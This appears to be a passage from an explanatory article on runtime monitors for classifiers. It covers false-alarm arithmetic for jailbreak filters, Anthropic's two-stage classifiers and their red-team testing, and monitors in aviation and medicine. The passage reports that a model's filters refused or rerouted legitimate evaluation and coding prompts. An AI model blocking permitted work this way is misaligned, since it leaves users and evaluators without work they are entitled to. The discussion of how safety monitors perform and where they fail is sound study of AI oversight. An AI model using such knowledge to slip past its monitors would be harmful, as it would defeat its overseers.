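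The second calculation is too favorable to the filter, because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. In the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, the best average detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 41.6%. With that detection rate, the filter would flag 416 attacks along with 9,990 ordinary prompts, so only 4% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. If the threshold were set on curated prompts and the false-alarm rate on real ones were 27.2%, only about 0.3% of flagged prompts would be attacks, even with 90% detection.

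The acceptable share depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. If it refuses them all, the 5% filter turns away about 56 ordinary users for each attack it stops, and the 1% filter about 11. Those rates may be reasonable for a filter that blocks instructions on building a weapon but absurd for one that blocks mild insults.

When attacks are rare, the share of inputs flagged is close to the false-alarm rate (5.085% compared with 5% in the example), so an engineer can track the false-alarm rate from day to day without labels. A sudden rise in the flagged share could mean a wave of attacks, a new kind of customer or a changed model, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to find out which.

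### Filters around deployed language models

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters around a chatbot, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the answer. The developers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false-alarm rate on real multi-turn conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and they increased compute use by 23.7%.

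*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that reduces both drawbacks by filtering in two stages. A linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If that score crosses a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier scores the exchange too, and the system decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe's threshold can be loose because crossing it triggers a second check instead of a refusal.

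Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. That refusal rate includes any real attacks, so it is only an upper limit on the false alarms. The filters needed 3.5% of the computing power of the earlier pair. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

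The same paper has a milder example of a threshold producing different refusal rates on different samples. Two earlier systems, set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages at the 5% setting, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed the monitored model's output by 4.8% when it shared that model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. In a replay of recorded attacks, the share that succeeded without triggering an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so an attack adapted to it could succeed more often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies similar filters for Google's models, concludes that distribution shift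 remains difficult for probes and for language models used as classifiers.

A system can also send a flagged request to a safer model instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters rerouted certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the system refused.

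Refusing or rerouting flagged prompts can interfere with legitimate use. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. On the ProgramBench test, the rerouting rate was 100%. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that reduced rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly to help users with everyday questions about health or coursework.

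### Monitors in aircraft, cars and hospitals

In safety engineering, a filter that checks a classifier while it operates is called a runtime monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes three things to monitor: whether the input belongs to the conditions the system was designed for, whether the output is plausible, and whether the network's internal representation of the situation is adequate. The paper proposes a monitor of the third kind for a camera-based landing system. The monitor discards a prediction if the internal representation lacks the features that the network's predictions normally rely on, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident.

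Output checks can use knowledge about the physical world that isn't reflected in a confidence score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor for object detectors that checks for objects of an implausible size or position, labels that flip between frames, and objects that suddenly disappear. Such a monitor can raise an alarm even when no single frame looks unusual.

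Early results in medicine were discouraging. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify unfamiliar patients. They excluded groups such as patients with epilepsy or planned admissions from training, then mixed them back in for testing. No method reliably identified the excluded groups, except for newborns, whose data differed most from everyone else's.

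They also multiplied one measurement per test by up to 10,000, an exaggerated version of the error a faulty device or misplaced decimal point might cause. Most networks became more confident, so a filter that flagged uncertain predictions did much worse than guessing. This would happen if logits grow with distance from the training data. The corrupted values caused fewer problems for models that estimated how common a patient's data were.

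Checking the range of each value can catch that kind of error. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a system that predicts how fast a language model will run on different hardware and gives a conformal interval for each prediction. For new workloads within the range of its measurements, the intervals contained the true speed about 80% of the time, as intended. Outside that range, they contained it in none of five cases, but a separate check flagged all five because at least one setting was outside the measured range. When the system abstains, it uses simple fixed rules instead. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a range check would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

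### Counting the errors a monitor prevents

A monitor that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs can still be a poor safeguard. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector for two network designs on 27 sets of altered, adversarial or unseen-class images. The detector accepted every ordinary image, including those the classifier got wrong. As a result, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests on unseen classes, the case that suits it best, and it missed more on altered and adversarial images.

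The share of errors a filter misses also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary images and every image of a fox, an animal unfamiliar to it. In a test with 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 foxes, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. With 1,000 ordinary images and only ten foxes, it catches 10 of 60 errors, or 17%.

The detector also rejects correct predictions on altered images. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would therefore reject about four correct predictions for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors by how well they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, whatever the source of the input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*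 (2024), which compares ways of choosing a monitor's threshold, uses the same standard.

When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, they ranked differently by errors caught than by OOD inputs caught. Judging monitors by the errors they catch also suggests a change in how to build them. A monitor usually learns what is normal from all the training data, including examples the classifier gets wrong. Removing those examples raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in wrongly rejected answers.

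Counting the errors a monitor prevents also lets a hospital weigh them against the cost of the fallback. Suppose again that a wrong reading costs ten times as much as having a doctor read the scan. If a monitor rejects 100 scans, of which the classifier would have misread 30, the hospital pays for 100 readings by a doctor and avoids errors that would have cost as much as 300 readings, assuming the doctor reads the scans correctly. If another monitor rejects 100 scans from an unfamiliar machine, of which the classifier would have misread 8, the hospital pays for 100 readings and avoids errors that would have cost as much as 80. The hospital would be better off without this second monitor, even if all 100 scans were out-of-distribution.
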